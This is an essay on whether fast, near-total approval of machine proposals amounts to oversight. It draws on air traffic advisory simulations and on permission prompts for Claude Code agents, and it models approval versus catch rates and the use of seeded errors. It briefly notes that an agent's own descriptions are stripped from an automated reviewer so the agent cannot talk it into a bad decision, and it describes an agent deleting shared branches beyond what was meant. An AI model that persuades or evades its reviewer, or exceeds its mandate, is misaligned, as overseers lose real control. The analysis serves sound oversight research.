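# Does approving machine-generated plans at high throughput still count as oversight?

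## What a controller or user does when approving a machine's plan

When a person approves machine-generated plans, software works out what to do next and the person decides whether it happens. Air traffic control has decades of experience with this arrangement, much of it in simulators. Software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close can also propose a turn or climb to keep them apart, and the controller accepts the proposal or does something else. More recently, programmers and other users have begun approving proposals from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. In both settings, proposals can arrive so often, and be right so often, that the person approves nearly all of them within seconds. It is then hard to tell from the outside whether the person is checking the work efficiently or only clicking.

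A controller responsible for a block of high-altitude airspace might have two airliners at the same altitude heading for the same point. The software predicts that they will pass too close and displays a new heading beside one of them. A pilot is waiting on the radio for an answer and another aircraft is about to enter the airspace, so the controller spends a few seconds on the suggested turn. That is long enough to glance at both aircraft and press a key, but perhaps too short to work out where the turn leads.

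Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. Some exist only on the programmer's own machine, others on a server the whole team uses. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and asks permission to run a one-line command that deletes them. This is its thirtieth request of the afternoon. The programmer may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives the command in a case adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. The afternoon of requests is invented for this example.

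### The controller's task and tools

Air traffic authorities divide the sky into sectors, and one controller or a small team works each sector. In en route airspace, away from airports, any two aircraft must typically stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a predicted breach of this minimum, and an actual breach is a loss of separation. Controllers prevent breaches by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions to turn, climb, descend or change speed.

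Spotting a conflict by hand takes some arithmetic. *Conflict Detection*, an aviation reference article, gives the example of an aircraft 100 miles from a crossing point, flying at 400 knots, which will reach it in 15 minutes. A second aircraft is 20 miles further back but 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile every minute and is 5 miles behind when the first reaches the crossing. The gap keeps shrinking after that because of the angle between their paths. The controller has to notice this pair among all the others and then act.

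Software first took over the task of spotting conflicts between aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, gives en route controllers a tool that predicts each aircraft's path from flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and tracking data, and finds conflicts. It shows a red alert for a predicted gap of 5 miles or less and a yellow alert for one between 5 and about 12 miles, according to the FAA glossary entry in Angle of Attack's *AIRCRAFT CONFLICT*. A separate alarm warns of more imminent conflicts. According to AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert*, its en route version looks two and a half minutes ahead, and a filter in the version for airspace around airports looks 40 seconds ahead.

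Trial planning came next. The controller enters a tentative change, such as a different altitude, and the software checks it for conflicts before anyone tells the pilot. If the change fails the check, the controller tries another. The FAA's *Decision Support Tools*, a chapter of the rules for US controllers, directs them to test solutions this way when their other duties permit.

The third kind of help is an advisory, a complete and specific solution, such as a new heading for one aircraft, which the controller may accept, modify or reject. According to *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013), the research organisation MITRE developed a tool that generated and ranked solutions in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but the system that the FAA eventually installed in all 20 of its en route centres kept only conflict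 detection and trial planning. An advisory leaves the controller to check the software's idea, reversing the roles in trial planning, where the software checks the controller's. Hah and colleagues list this reversal among their concerns because a controller with both automated detection and automated solutions may end up monitoring the automation instead of taking an active part.

### One advisory, from detection to clearance

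Suppose a system of this kind is monitoring the two airliners in the worked example. The software extrapolates both paths, predicts that the aircraft will come within 5 miles of each other, and searches for a change that removes the conflict. MITRE's later prototype could search for turns, climbs in steps, or any kind of solution, and could rank the results.

Systems differ in when they show the controller a result. In the FAA's experiment, the advisory appeared once a controller began to enter a clearance. An article in the aerospace magazine Leonardo Times describes MUFASA, a European research project that started in 2011, in which the system suggested a solution to each conflict it detected and controllers accepted or rejected each suggestion in real time.

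To review the proposed turn properly, the controller then has to check whether the conflict is real, whether the turn would clear it, and whether it would send the aircraft towards a third one or into a neighbouring sector at an awkward moment. The FAA also asks controllers to consider surrounding traffic, flight efficiency and airspace users' preferences when working out a solution. A controller who spotted the conflict earlier and already has a turn in mind can compare the two turns in a moment, while one who is seeing it for the first time has to work out the whole situation from scratch. An approval given in two seconds may therefore follow a real check or no check at all.

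When a controller accepts an advisory, it becomes a clearance. A controller who modifies it keeps the general idea and changes the details. In the FAA experiment, for example, the software's best solution was sometimes an altitude that convention reserves for traffic flying the other way, so controllers chose a different altitude, which took extra time. A controller who rejects the advisory still has to solve the original problem, with less time left because the aircraft have kept flying.

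Finally, the controller tells the pilot, by voice or by data link, which carries routine instructions as short text messages on a screen. *Flight Crew cooperation during Controller-Pilot Datalink Communication Trials* describes data link as used only for messages that are not time-critical. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) points out that a controller can carry out a recommendation by speaking the clearance or by relaying it over data link with a single input. Speaking probably helps review, because a controller who says the new heading aloud and hears the pilot repeat it gets two more chances to notice that it is wrong. The controller keeps watching afterwards, since the pilot may misread even a correct clearance or be unable to comply with it.

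### One permission prompt

A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve one action by an AI agent before it runs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a full example from a session in Manual mode, where the agent asks before most actions that could change something.

The agent first composes a command, in this case `npm test`, which runs a project's automated tests. The program around the AI model compares the command with a set of rules. Some rules block a command outright, some force a question, and some let it through. Commands that only read files mostly run without a question. If the rules leave the matter open, a box appears with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and a question about whether to proceed. There are four answers:

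- *Yes* runs this command once.
- *Yes, and don't ask again* runs it and saves a rule that also covers later commands beginning with `npm test`, in future sessions as well as this one.
- *Yes, and switch to auto mode* runs it and hands most later reviews to a second AI model.
- *No* refuses it.

With two of these answers, the user approves much more than the command on the screen. A tired user who picks the second answer also approves future commands that nobody has written yet.

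The prompt has no option that directly corresponds to modifying an advisory. The user can attach a comment to either a yes or a no, but a comment on a yes reaches the agent only after the command has run. To change the command, the user has to refuse it and explain why. The agent then receives the explanation and continues. A refusal without a comment normally stops the agent's turn.

The user also has to check different things than the controller does. The prompt shows the exact command, which is enough to judge `npm test`. To judge the branch deletion, the programmer also needs to know which branches match the pattern and whether colleagues still want them. The description is a weak guide because it comes from the agent under review. Anthropic says it strips the agent's descriptions and commentary from what its own automated reviewer sees, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into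 a bad decision. Refusal does less harm than in the control room, though, because the files usually stay as they are while a prompt waits for an answer.

### Approving an action and approving a plan

Claude Code can also ask for approval of a whole plan. In plan mode, the agent reads and explores the code, then writes out the changes it proposes, and it normally edits nothing until the user agrees. The user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or tell the agent to keep planning. Modifying a proposal is hard when the agent prompts for approval of single actions, but the user can open a plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

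Approving a plan and approving individual commands expose different mistakes. Someone who reads a plan can see that the agent has misunderstood the job, which may not be apparent from any one command. But a plan can omit details that matter. "Remove stale branches" looks harmless in a plan, and the user can tell that the branches are on the shared server only from the eventual command. Air traffic controllers face a similar choice. A controller can tell a pilot to turn and decide later when to bring the aircraft back on course, or can issue a change that settles the rest of the route. The second option means approving more at once, but it also gives the software a full path to check against other traffic.

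Users seem to treat plans differently from permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. They may reject a plan just because they don't want what it proposes, not because it is dangerous.

### Consent and exception

Everything described so far is management by consent, in which nothing happens until the person agrees. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the person vetoes. The two are adjacent on the National Research Council's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead.

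| What the person does | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Refuses in time | The action does not happen | The action does not happen |
| Does nothing | The action does not happen | The action goes ahead |

Only the last row differs, so consent protects against a reviewer who is absent, distracted or overloaded. It doesn't protect against one who approves by reflex, because that person never ends up in the last row. If a user approves every prompt without reading it, the results are the same as with no prompts, apart from the delay.

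When a machine needs a person's consent to act, doing nothing can still be dangerous. A programmer who doesn't answer a request to delete some branches is delayed, but if a controller doesn't answer an advisory, two aircraft keep converging. This is one reason designers of air traffic systems have been drawn to management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person vetoes it.

The idea is older than computers. In 1911 the management theorist Frederick Taylor recommended that managers see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already picked out the unusually good and bad results. In the 1990s, proposals for future air traffic control gave controllers a similar role, with pilots choosing their own routes and controllers stepping in when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods tested the proposal in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) by taking working controllers,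 pilots and dispatchers through invented incidents under the future rules. Stepping in early added to controllers' workload and was hard to justify, because the trouble might resolve itself, but waiting meant taking over when the situation was already deteriorating. An automatic warning did not remove the problem, since someone still had to choose its threshold, and thresholds tend to trigger too early or too late. Because the system did not exist yet, the study explains how the difficulty arises but does not measure how often controllers would misjudge when to step in.

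Mercer et al. (2014) analyse a 2012 simulation. In its most advanced condition, the automation found conflicts, issued the solutions itself and alerted controllers only to exceptional circumstances.

Users of AI agents have been moving the same way. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* (February 2026), experienced users approve fewer individual steps and let the agent run, but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. Interactive Claude Code sessions have since come to start in auto mode as usual, so users now have to choose manual prompts. In auto mode, a second model blocks actions it classifies as risky, and control returns to the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Otherwise, the person supervises and may step in.

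### Attention, and a test for oversight

Both arrangements depend on the person noticing the occasional bad proposal. Psychologists call this vigilance, meaning sustained attention to a task in which the events that matter are rare, and people are poor at it. According to the National Research Council's summary of the research, observers become less ready to report events when they are rare, so they miss more of them or react late.

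Automation complacency is checking a machine's work too little because the machine is usually right. It comes more from trust than from boredom, and it can affect someone who is very busy. In 1993 experiments cited by the National Research Council, people noticed fewer failures of a highly and consistently reliable automated system than when they did the same task by hand. The effect was greatest when they had several tasks at once, as controllers usually do. Improving the machine makes its errors rarer and therefore harder for the person to catch.

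So a person's presence in the loop and a record of their clicks are both weak evidence of oversight. As a working test, a review is oversight to the extent that it would probably stop a bad plan. A hundred approvals of harmless test runs therefore don't count for or against the programmer. The test is what the same programmer would do with the branch deletion. The review must also be what stops the plan, so if a standing rule would have blocked the command anyway, the human check added nothing in that case. Oversight is a matter of degree, since a controller may reliably stop a turn into another aircraft but miss one that causes trouble two sectors away.

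The test does not measure speed, so an approval can pass after two seconds or fail after two minutes. It therefore helps to separate the approval rate, the share of all proposals that a reviewer accepts, from the catch rate, the share of bad proposals that the reviewer stops or corrects.

This is one possible standard. Others are based on authority, meaning whether the person had the power to refuse, or on responsibility, meaning who is accountable for the outcome. A reviewer could meet both of these standards and still approve every bad plan.

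## What an approval rate can and cannot show

Software records every approval and refusal, so an organisation can read its approval rate straight from the log. The catch rate, which is the share of bad proposals that reviewers refuse, is much harder to get because the log doesn't record which approved proposals were bad. The approval rate can't substitute for it. Someone who approves 97% of proposals may still be checking every one. If 3% of proposals are bad, a reviewer who refuses all of those and nothing else will have a 97% approval rate.

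Three quantities determine the approval rate, A:

- *p* is the share of all proposals that are bad.
- *h* is the catch rate.
- *f* is the false rejection rate, the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects.

Good proposals make up 1 − p of the total, and the reviewer approves 1 − f of those. Bad proposals make up the remaining p, and the reviewer lets 1 − h of them through. Adding the two groups gives:

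A = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h)

The first term represents sound proposals that the reviewer approves, and the second represents flawed ones that the reviewer fails to catch. A proposal that the reviewer modifies counts here as not approved.

Suppose 2% of proposals are bad. A careful reviewer catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones, so A = 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.10, or 97.2%. Another reviewer reads nothing and refuses 2.8% of proposals at random. That reviewer also approves 97.2%, but catches only 2.8% of the bad ones. Over 1,000 proposals, the results look like this:

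| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 972 | 972 |
| Bad proposals stopped, out of 20 | 18 | about 1 |
| Bad proposals approved | 2 | about 19 |
| Good proposals rejected, out of 980 | about 10 | about 27 |

Anthropic infers from Claude Code users' 97% approval rate that many of them click reflexively. That may well be true, but either reviewer in the table would produce roughly the same rate. Anthropic's separate experiment, in which it showed testers a dangerous command and recorded whether they approved it, is much better evidence.

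An approval rate limits how high the catch rate can be. A reviewer stops a bad proposal only by refusing or changing it, so the catch rate h can be at most (1 − A)/p, where A is the approval rate and p is the share of proposals that are bad. If a reviewer approves 97% of proposals and an audit finds that 10% were bad, the reviewer caught at most 30% of the bad ones. If only 2% were bad, the ceiling is above 100%, so the approval rate doesn't limit the catch rate at all.

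Scoring reviewers by their share of correct decisions doesn't help much, because the careful reviewer is right 98.8% of the time and someone who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) met the same problem in *Separation Management* when they assessed the FAA's conflict detection software. They estimated from 12 earlier studies, with a wide margin of error, that automation must be right about 65% of the time to improve its users' performance. The software met that threshold when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, and fell short when they counted none of them.

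A manager could learn more by reading the refusals, and the example has only about 28. Eighteen of the careful reviewer's refusals stopped something bad, compared with perhaps one of the random reviewer's. But a reviewer who stops only blatant errors would also do well on this check, no matter how many subtle ones got through.

### Low approval rates and disputed errors

A low approval rate is no easier to interpret. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying* describes experiments that gave air traffic controllers conformal advisories, which match the way a particular controller would solve a conflict. Researchers built these advisories from each controller's own performance, but controllers still rejected 25% of them. Taste, inconsistency or dislike of taking advice from a machine could explain why they turned down their own solutions. If the careful reviewer were equally picky,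 with f at 25%, the approval rate would fall to 73.7% and the catch rate would stay at 90%.

People can also disagree about which proposals are bad, and then p, h and f all depend on whose judgement is used. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model play three reviewers and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. If the rest are treated as bad, p is 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's labels and 64% by the cautious reviewer's. Turan chose mostly hard cases, and simulated reviewers may not disagree as people do, so the gap for ordinary work could be much smaller.

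Air traffic control has a firmer standard, the separation minimum. Rein and colleagues discuss a 2011 FAA analysis that still graded conflicts by degree, because many controllers would monitor two aircraft passing just over 5 miles apart.

### How volume adds up

The expected number of bad plans that pass is N·p·(1 − h), where N is the number of proposals. For the careful reviewer, 1,000 proposals contain 20 bad ones, of which 2 pass. With 10,000 proposals, 20 bad ones pass, and with 100,000, 200 pass, while the approval rate stays at 97.2%.

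Better software can offset the extra volume. If p falls from 2% to 0.2% while N rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the expected number is again 2. The approval rate rises to 98.8%, although the reviewer is just as careful as before.

These calculations assume that the catch rate stays constant as the workload grows, but in models of reviewer fatigue such as Turan's, it does not. The calculations also count every bad plan equally, whether it deletes a scratch file or puts two aircraft on the same course.

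### Skill and readiness to say no

A reviewer can miss a bad proposal because it looks just like a good one, or because it looks slightly odd but the reviewer approves it anyway. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, separates these cases. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

On this account, each proposal looks more or less wrong to the reviewer. Bad proposals look worse on average, but some sound commands look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. The reviewer refuses any proposal that looks wrong enough to pass a threshold. Skill is how much worse bad proposals look to the reviewer than good ones on average, and readiness to refuse depends on where the reviewer sets the threshold.

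In the simplest version, both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, and skill is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on the curve. The careful reviewer's d′ is about 3.6. The random reviewer's is zero, because h and f are equal. The next table keeps skill at 3.6 and p at 2%, and changes only the threshold:

| Readiness to say no | False rejection rate | Catch rate | Approval rate | Bad proposals approved per 1,000 |
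|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 70% | 98.5% | 6 |
| As in the example | 1% | 90% | 97.2% | 2 |
| High | 5% | 97.5% | 93.1% | 0.5 |

A change in one reviewer's approval rate can be informative even when the rate itself is not. If the mix of proposals and the reviewer's skill have stayed the same, a rise from 97.2% to 98.5% means that the reviewer has become more reluctant to refuse and is missing three times as many errors. But an improvement in the software would also raise the rate.

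This distinction affects which remedies are likely to work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time and gaps in training among the reasons people miss relevant cues. Better displays or training might help reviewers notice those cues, but would do less for a reviewer who notices them and approves anyway.

When events are rare, people miss a larger share of them, mainly, it seems, because their threshold for reporting one rises. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for targets such as weapons in luggage. When targets become rare, people also raise fewer false alarms, as they would if the threshold had risen. Professional screeners and radiologists show much the same pattern as novices. A reviewer of mostly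 sound plans is also looking for something rare, although judging a plan differs from searching an image.

### Measuring the catch rate

Calculating h requires knowing how many proposals were bad, including the ones nobody noticed. Counting accidents would miss many bad plans, because they do no visible harm or do it much later. The practical options are to audit past decisions or to insert seeded errors, which are bad proposals planted on purpose.

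In an audit, a second person slowly checks a sample of approved proposals. This exposes the random reviewer fairly quickly, since about 2 in every 100 of that reviewer's approvals are bad. Only about 1 in 500 of the careful reviewer's approvals is bad, so an auditor would have to check thousands to estimate the rate well. The auditor can also miss bad proposals.

Seeding is quicker because the organiser already knows the answers. If a reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when colleagues reported operations with no complications. A reviewer who catches all of 30 seeded errors could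 still have a true miss rate of about 10%. A single miss among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 seeds with no misses.

Comparing individual reviewers takes many seeds too. Airports have long tested screeners this way, using X-ray machines that project images of weapons and bombs into pictures of real bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such seeds shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 seeds per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Textbooks recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for the person. By the formula that Buser and colleagues tested, those levels would take roughly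 170 and 390 seeds per screener. Anthropic's experiment, published in August 2026, used one dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers, which is plenty for estimating the group's catch rate but gives almost no information about any one tester.

Seeds are only useful if they resemble real errors. The airport scores predicted how well screeners caught real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through, but 100 seeds were enough only where screeners caught fewer than 90% of the seeds on average, because scores are too close together to distinguish screeners when nearly everyone catches nearly everything. Software defects can vary enormously in how hard they are to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people reviewed a coding agent's work, which sometimes contained a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. The share of people who found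 and fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so an organisation could get almost any catch rate it liked by choosing the seeds.

Planting too many seeds also makes reviewers look better at catching errors than they are, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The airport put seeds in 2.9% of bags, so a screener has to look at about 3,400 bags to see 100 seeds.

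The seeds must be harmless as well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for documenting how far firms can rely on their AI agents, includes tests with wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. That is feasible for a shell command, but proposing a wrong heading for a real airliner would be much harder to justify, which is one reason to measure air traffic controllers' catch rates in simulators.

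### What decision time adds

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also treats approval time as evidence of whether an approval is genuine. Extremely short times clearly are evidence, because nobody reads a forty-line script in half a second. Unless the reviewer had already seen the script, they could not have checked its contents in that time.

Above that minimum, longer times tend to go with better review. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Confidence was a much worse guide, as people rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. The timing covered the whole task, so some of the extra five minutes probably went on repairing the code, and the result doesn't prove that slowing people down would help them catch more.

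Still, a fast decision can be sound, as when the controller already has a turn in mind. In the experiments with conformal advisories, controllers responded faster when the advice matched their own approach. A better display can also save time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People using it found the agent's errors faster. Their accuracy did not change meaningfully, but they became more confident.

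Review times are probably most useful for comparing one reviewer's decisions with each other. If a programmer takes two seconds over a routine test run and twenty over a command that deletes shared branches, the programmer is at least telling the two apart. If both take two seconds, that is a reason to test the programmer with some deliberately flawed plans. A gradual speeding up is harder to judge, because people get faster with practice but also when bad plans are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets decide more quickly that nothing is there and find fewer of the targets.

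## Simulations in which controllers asked the automation for a solution

In August 2012, NASA ran a simulation in which air traffic controllers could ask software to solve a conflict and then use or discard the solution. They discarded more than half of the solutions they saw, yet they said they had confidence in the software and kept asking it for solutions. An FAA experiment published in 2013 also let controllers use or ignore advisories. Neither study included planted errors, so neither measures how often controllers catch them, but both help explain why controllers reject advice.

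### NASA's four conditions

The simulation covered five adjacent high-altitude sectors run from Cleveland. One radar controller, who watches the display and talks to pilots, worked each sector, and a supervisor could send in an assistant when it got busy. The five controllers and two supervisors were front-line managers from FAA centres, one of them recently retired. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior during a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2014), describe four conditions, which stood for successive stages in modernising US air traffic control:

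| Condition | Traffic | Aircraft with data link | Help with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Close to 2012 levels | None | Software detects conflicts |
| Minimum | 20% higher | 25%, for routine handovers only | Adds trial planning with instant feedback |
| Moderate | 50% higher | 50%, including route and altitude changes | Adds solutions on request |
| Maximum | 100% higher | All | Software solves most conflicts itself |

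The researchers raised the traffic because they worried that better tools would otherwise leave the controllers with too little to do, so traffic, data link and automation all increased together. NASA also ran the conditions in order of increasing traffic and automation, so the controllers had more practice by the end. A difference between two conditions could come from any of these four factors.

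### Solutions on request

In the Moderate condition, a controller asked for a solution by clicking on the label beside an aircraft. Clicking on the altitude made the software look first for a climb or descent, and clicking on an arrow made it look first for a turn. Clicking on the countdown to the predicted loss of separation showed that the controller preferred to move that aircraft but left the type of manoeuvre open. The software then searched for a conflict-free path and drew it on the display, and the controller could send, adjust or cancel it. Controllers mostly clicked on the countdown, usually with eight or nine minutes left, so they rarely had to decide in a hurry.

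Homola, Morey and colleagues analysed six 40-minute runs in *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment* (2013). The software detected 727 different conflicts and showed some to more than one controller, for a total of 1,073 displayed conflicts. Controllers asked for a solution in 22% of these. In 14% they opened a separate menu showing which altitudes were clear of other traffic.

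The number 354 appears twice in the results, and it counts two different things:

- Controllers used at least one of the two tools in 354 displayed conflicts, or 33% of the total.
- Controllers asked for a solution 354 times. They asked in only about 236 conflicts, but sometimes more than once about the same one.

For 72 of the 354 requests, the software found no solution within its limits. Homola and colleagues set aside another 24, for example because the controller had clicked by accident or the conflict had disappeared during the search. Controllers accepted 118 (46%) of the remaining 258 displayed solutions and rejected 140 (54%).

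Accepting a solution meant sending it to the aircraft, entering it as a new route, or proposing it to a neighbouring controller. If a controller cancelled a solution and then issued an identical instruction, the researchers counted the solution as accepted. They had no separate category for solutions that a controller modified.

### Why controllers rejected solutions

The high rejection rate surprised the researchers, who looked for circumstances in which it was higher or lower. Three made a noticeable difference:

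| Circumstance | Rejection rate | Alternative | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller must reach the aircraft by voice | 74% | Controller can use data link | 47% |
| Another controller is responsible for the aircraft | 75% | The controller who asked is responsible | 51% |
| Predicted loss of separation is outside the sector | 67% | It is inside the sector | 45% |

In each case, the solution that controllers rejected more often also took more work to carry out, or was less clearly their job. To give an instruction by voice, the controller has to read it out and then enter the new route by hand. Moving another controller's aircraft requires that controller's agreement. A controller can often leave a conflict in the next sector to the controller there.

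Mercer and colleagues' figures support this explanation for data link. The figures cover conflicts between one aircraft with data link and one without, including those that controllers solved unaided. In the Minimum condition, where data link could not carry route changes, controllers moved the aircraft without data link in 51% of cases and the one with it in 41%. In the Moderate condition, where controllers could send a new route with a click, they moved the data-link aircraft in 56% of cases and the other in 38%.

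The three circumstances probably overlap, since an aircraft under another controller is often outside the sector too. Homola and colleagues examined them one at a time, so their separate effects are unclear. The comparison by responsibility is the least reliable because, judging from the percentages, only about 35 of the 258 solutions involved another controller's aircraft.

None of these reasons makes a solution unsafe. The software had checked every displayed solution for conflicts, and the researchers did not grade the solutions independently. The controllers' false rejection rate was 54% if all the solutions were sound. If a few were unsound, the data don't show whether the controllers rejected those.

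The researchers also reviewed video, voice recordings and flight paths to see what happened after each of the 140 rejections. Most often, the controller tried to solve the conflict by moving the other aircraft. The next most common responses were using a different kind of manoeuvre, often a change of altitude instead of the turn the software had suggested, and leaving the conflict until the aircraft passed to another controller. Some conflicts disappeared without anyone acting.

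Despite this, the controllers' average confidence in the solutions was 5.5 out of 7, and nobody gave less than 4. Two of the five ranked the tool first among those they had, and the other three ranked it second. They also kept using it steadily, displaying an average of 43 solutions per run. Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers were sometimes "testing the waters" by asking for a solution to see how a new path would fit with the surrounding traffic, then working out their own. This seems plausible, because asking took only a click and they could learn something even from a path they rejected. If so, the approval rate would be a poor measure of how useful the advice was.

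### Five controllers in five sectors

Controllers used the tool least in the two sectors with the most conflicts, 59 and 79. The controller in sector 59 asked for a solution in 6% of conflicts, while the one in sector 49, which had the fewest conflicts, asked in 34%. This may mean that busy controllers stop asking for advice.

But each sector had only one controller, so the effect of a busy sector can't be separated from the habits of the person working it. The controller in sector 59 opened the altitude menu in 26% of conflicts, more than anyone else, and may simply have preferred that tool.

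*Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) reports other differences between the sectors, measured in the Maximum condition. Aircraft took longest to cross sector 49, which gave its controller more time and space. Sector 79 had the largest share of climbing and descending aircraft, whose paths are harder to predict. The controllers also influenced the number of conflicts, since the one in sector 38 resolved some situations before the software registered a conflict.

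The overall approval rate of 46% is also less certain than 258 decisions would suggest, because only five people made them. If the decisions had been independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. But decisions by the same person tend to be alike, and the controller in sector 26 mostly accepted solutions while the one in sector 38 mostly rejected them. A standard correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person, about 52 here, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If ρ were 0.1, an illustrative value, the 258 decisions would give about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the margin would be about 15 points. With so few people, the true margin is probably wider.

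Because controllers chose when to ask for help, the conflicts in which they asked were not a random sample, and studying more controllers would not change that. For example, they asked in 29% of conflicts between two data-link aircraft and 19% of the others. The 46% therefore covers only solutions they had chosen to see, and they might treat a solution to every conflict quite differently. A controller who asks is also already paying attention to the conflict, so the study provides little evidence about reflexive approval, which is more likely when proposals arrive without being requested.

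These five experienced controllers rejected most of the tool's suggestions but kept using it and expressed confidence in it. Although the study was small, it shows that a low approval rate does not have to mean distrust.

### When the automation acted unless a controller stopped it

In the Maximum condition, the software solved a conflict itself if the solution stayed within set limits, such as 90 seconds of delay or a 60-degree turn. It passed anything beyond those limits to the controller. Conflicts could appear on the display ten minutes ahead, but the software sent no solution until eight minutes were left, so a controller had time to look or act first. If a conflict was still unresolved at three minutes, an emergency function displayed a turn, and at two minutes it sent the turn to the aircraft.

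Controllers handled routine conflicts through management by exception. A controller could type a command to stop the software from sending anything to a particular aircraft.

*Controller Inhibition of Automated Conflict Resolutions in a Maximum NextGen Condition* (Hunt, Homola and colleagues, 2014) reports that controllers inhibited the software in 51 conflicts across six 40-minute runs. Of these, 21 were in sector 38, 19 in sector 79, and 11 in the other three sectors combined. The experimenters had suggested the inhibition in seven of the 51. Cabrall and colleagues give a total of 100 for the same runs because they counted each aircraft separately, and controllers usually inhibited both aircraft in a conflict. Inhibitions lasted just under two minutes on average.

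For comparison, the software sent 288 conflict solutions without any controller involvement. The ratio of inhibited conflicts to solutions sent would not be a veto rate, because some of the inhibited conflicts would have disappeared before the software acted.

In sectors 38 and 79, controllers inhibited the software in 40 conflicts. In 19 of these they judged that the alert was false and waited for it to clear, and in 16 they changed an aircraft's altitude instead. A typical false alert involved a climbing aircraft that the controller could see would be safely above the other one in time. The emergency function could only turn aircraft, and several controllers said that stopping a climb would have been better.

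So when controllers used their veto, they were mostly preventing unnecessary or clumsy manoeuvres. They seem to have been good at recognising these, but the studies include no count of the unnecessary manoeuvres controllers approved, so the share they caught is unknown.

Boredom also played a part. The controller in sector 79 said, "Since I'm not doing anything, let me NU those." NU is the command that inhibits the software. Traffic was about twice the normal level, yet the controllers' average workload ratings were all towards the low end of the scale. Because Hunt and colleagues collected data in this condition for only one day, they expect such problems to become more common with longer exposure.

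Some controllers behaved consistently across the two conditions. The controller in sector 38, who had mostly rejected solutions in the Moderate condition, wrote, "I don't always trust the solutions the computer comes up with". The one in sector 49, who had asked for solutions most often, largely left the software to work and never rated the workload above 2 out of 6. But the controller in sector 59, who had asked least often, still let the software handle a large share of the conflicts.

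The safety figures look good for full automation. There were 15 losses of separation in the Moderate condition and only two in the Maximum condition, despite heavier traffic. Cabrall and colleagues attribute those two to faults in the simulation, including a simulated pilot who did not follow an instruction. Homola's *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels* (2008), a thesis based on an earlier simulation, also reported significant safety benefits from automation.

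Still, the Moderate condition was unusually awkward because it mixed voice and data-link aircraft, and the controllers had less practice by that point. The request tool doesn't seem to have caused the 15 losses in that condition, since controllers had tried it in only two of those conflicts. In one, the alert came less than a minute before the loss, and in the other, the software failed three times to find a solution.

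### The FAA's test of advisories

In the FAA experiment, twelve working controllers handled traffic in two simulated Kansas City sectors. A radar controller and an associate, who helps with planning and coordination, shared each sector. Every controller worked some runs in which neither had advisories, some in which only the associate did, and some in which both did. Even without advisories, software detected conflicts for them and menus showed which altitudes and headings were clear, so the experiment tested what a specific recommendation adds to those tools. Traffic rose during each 50-minute run from about a third of the sector's warning level to 150% of it.

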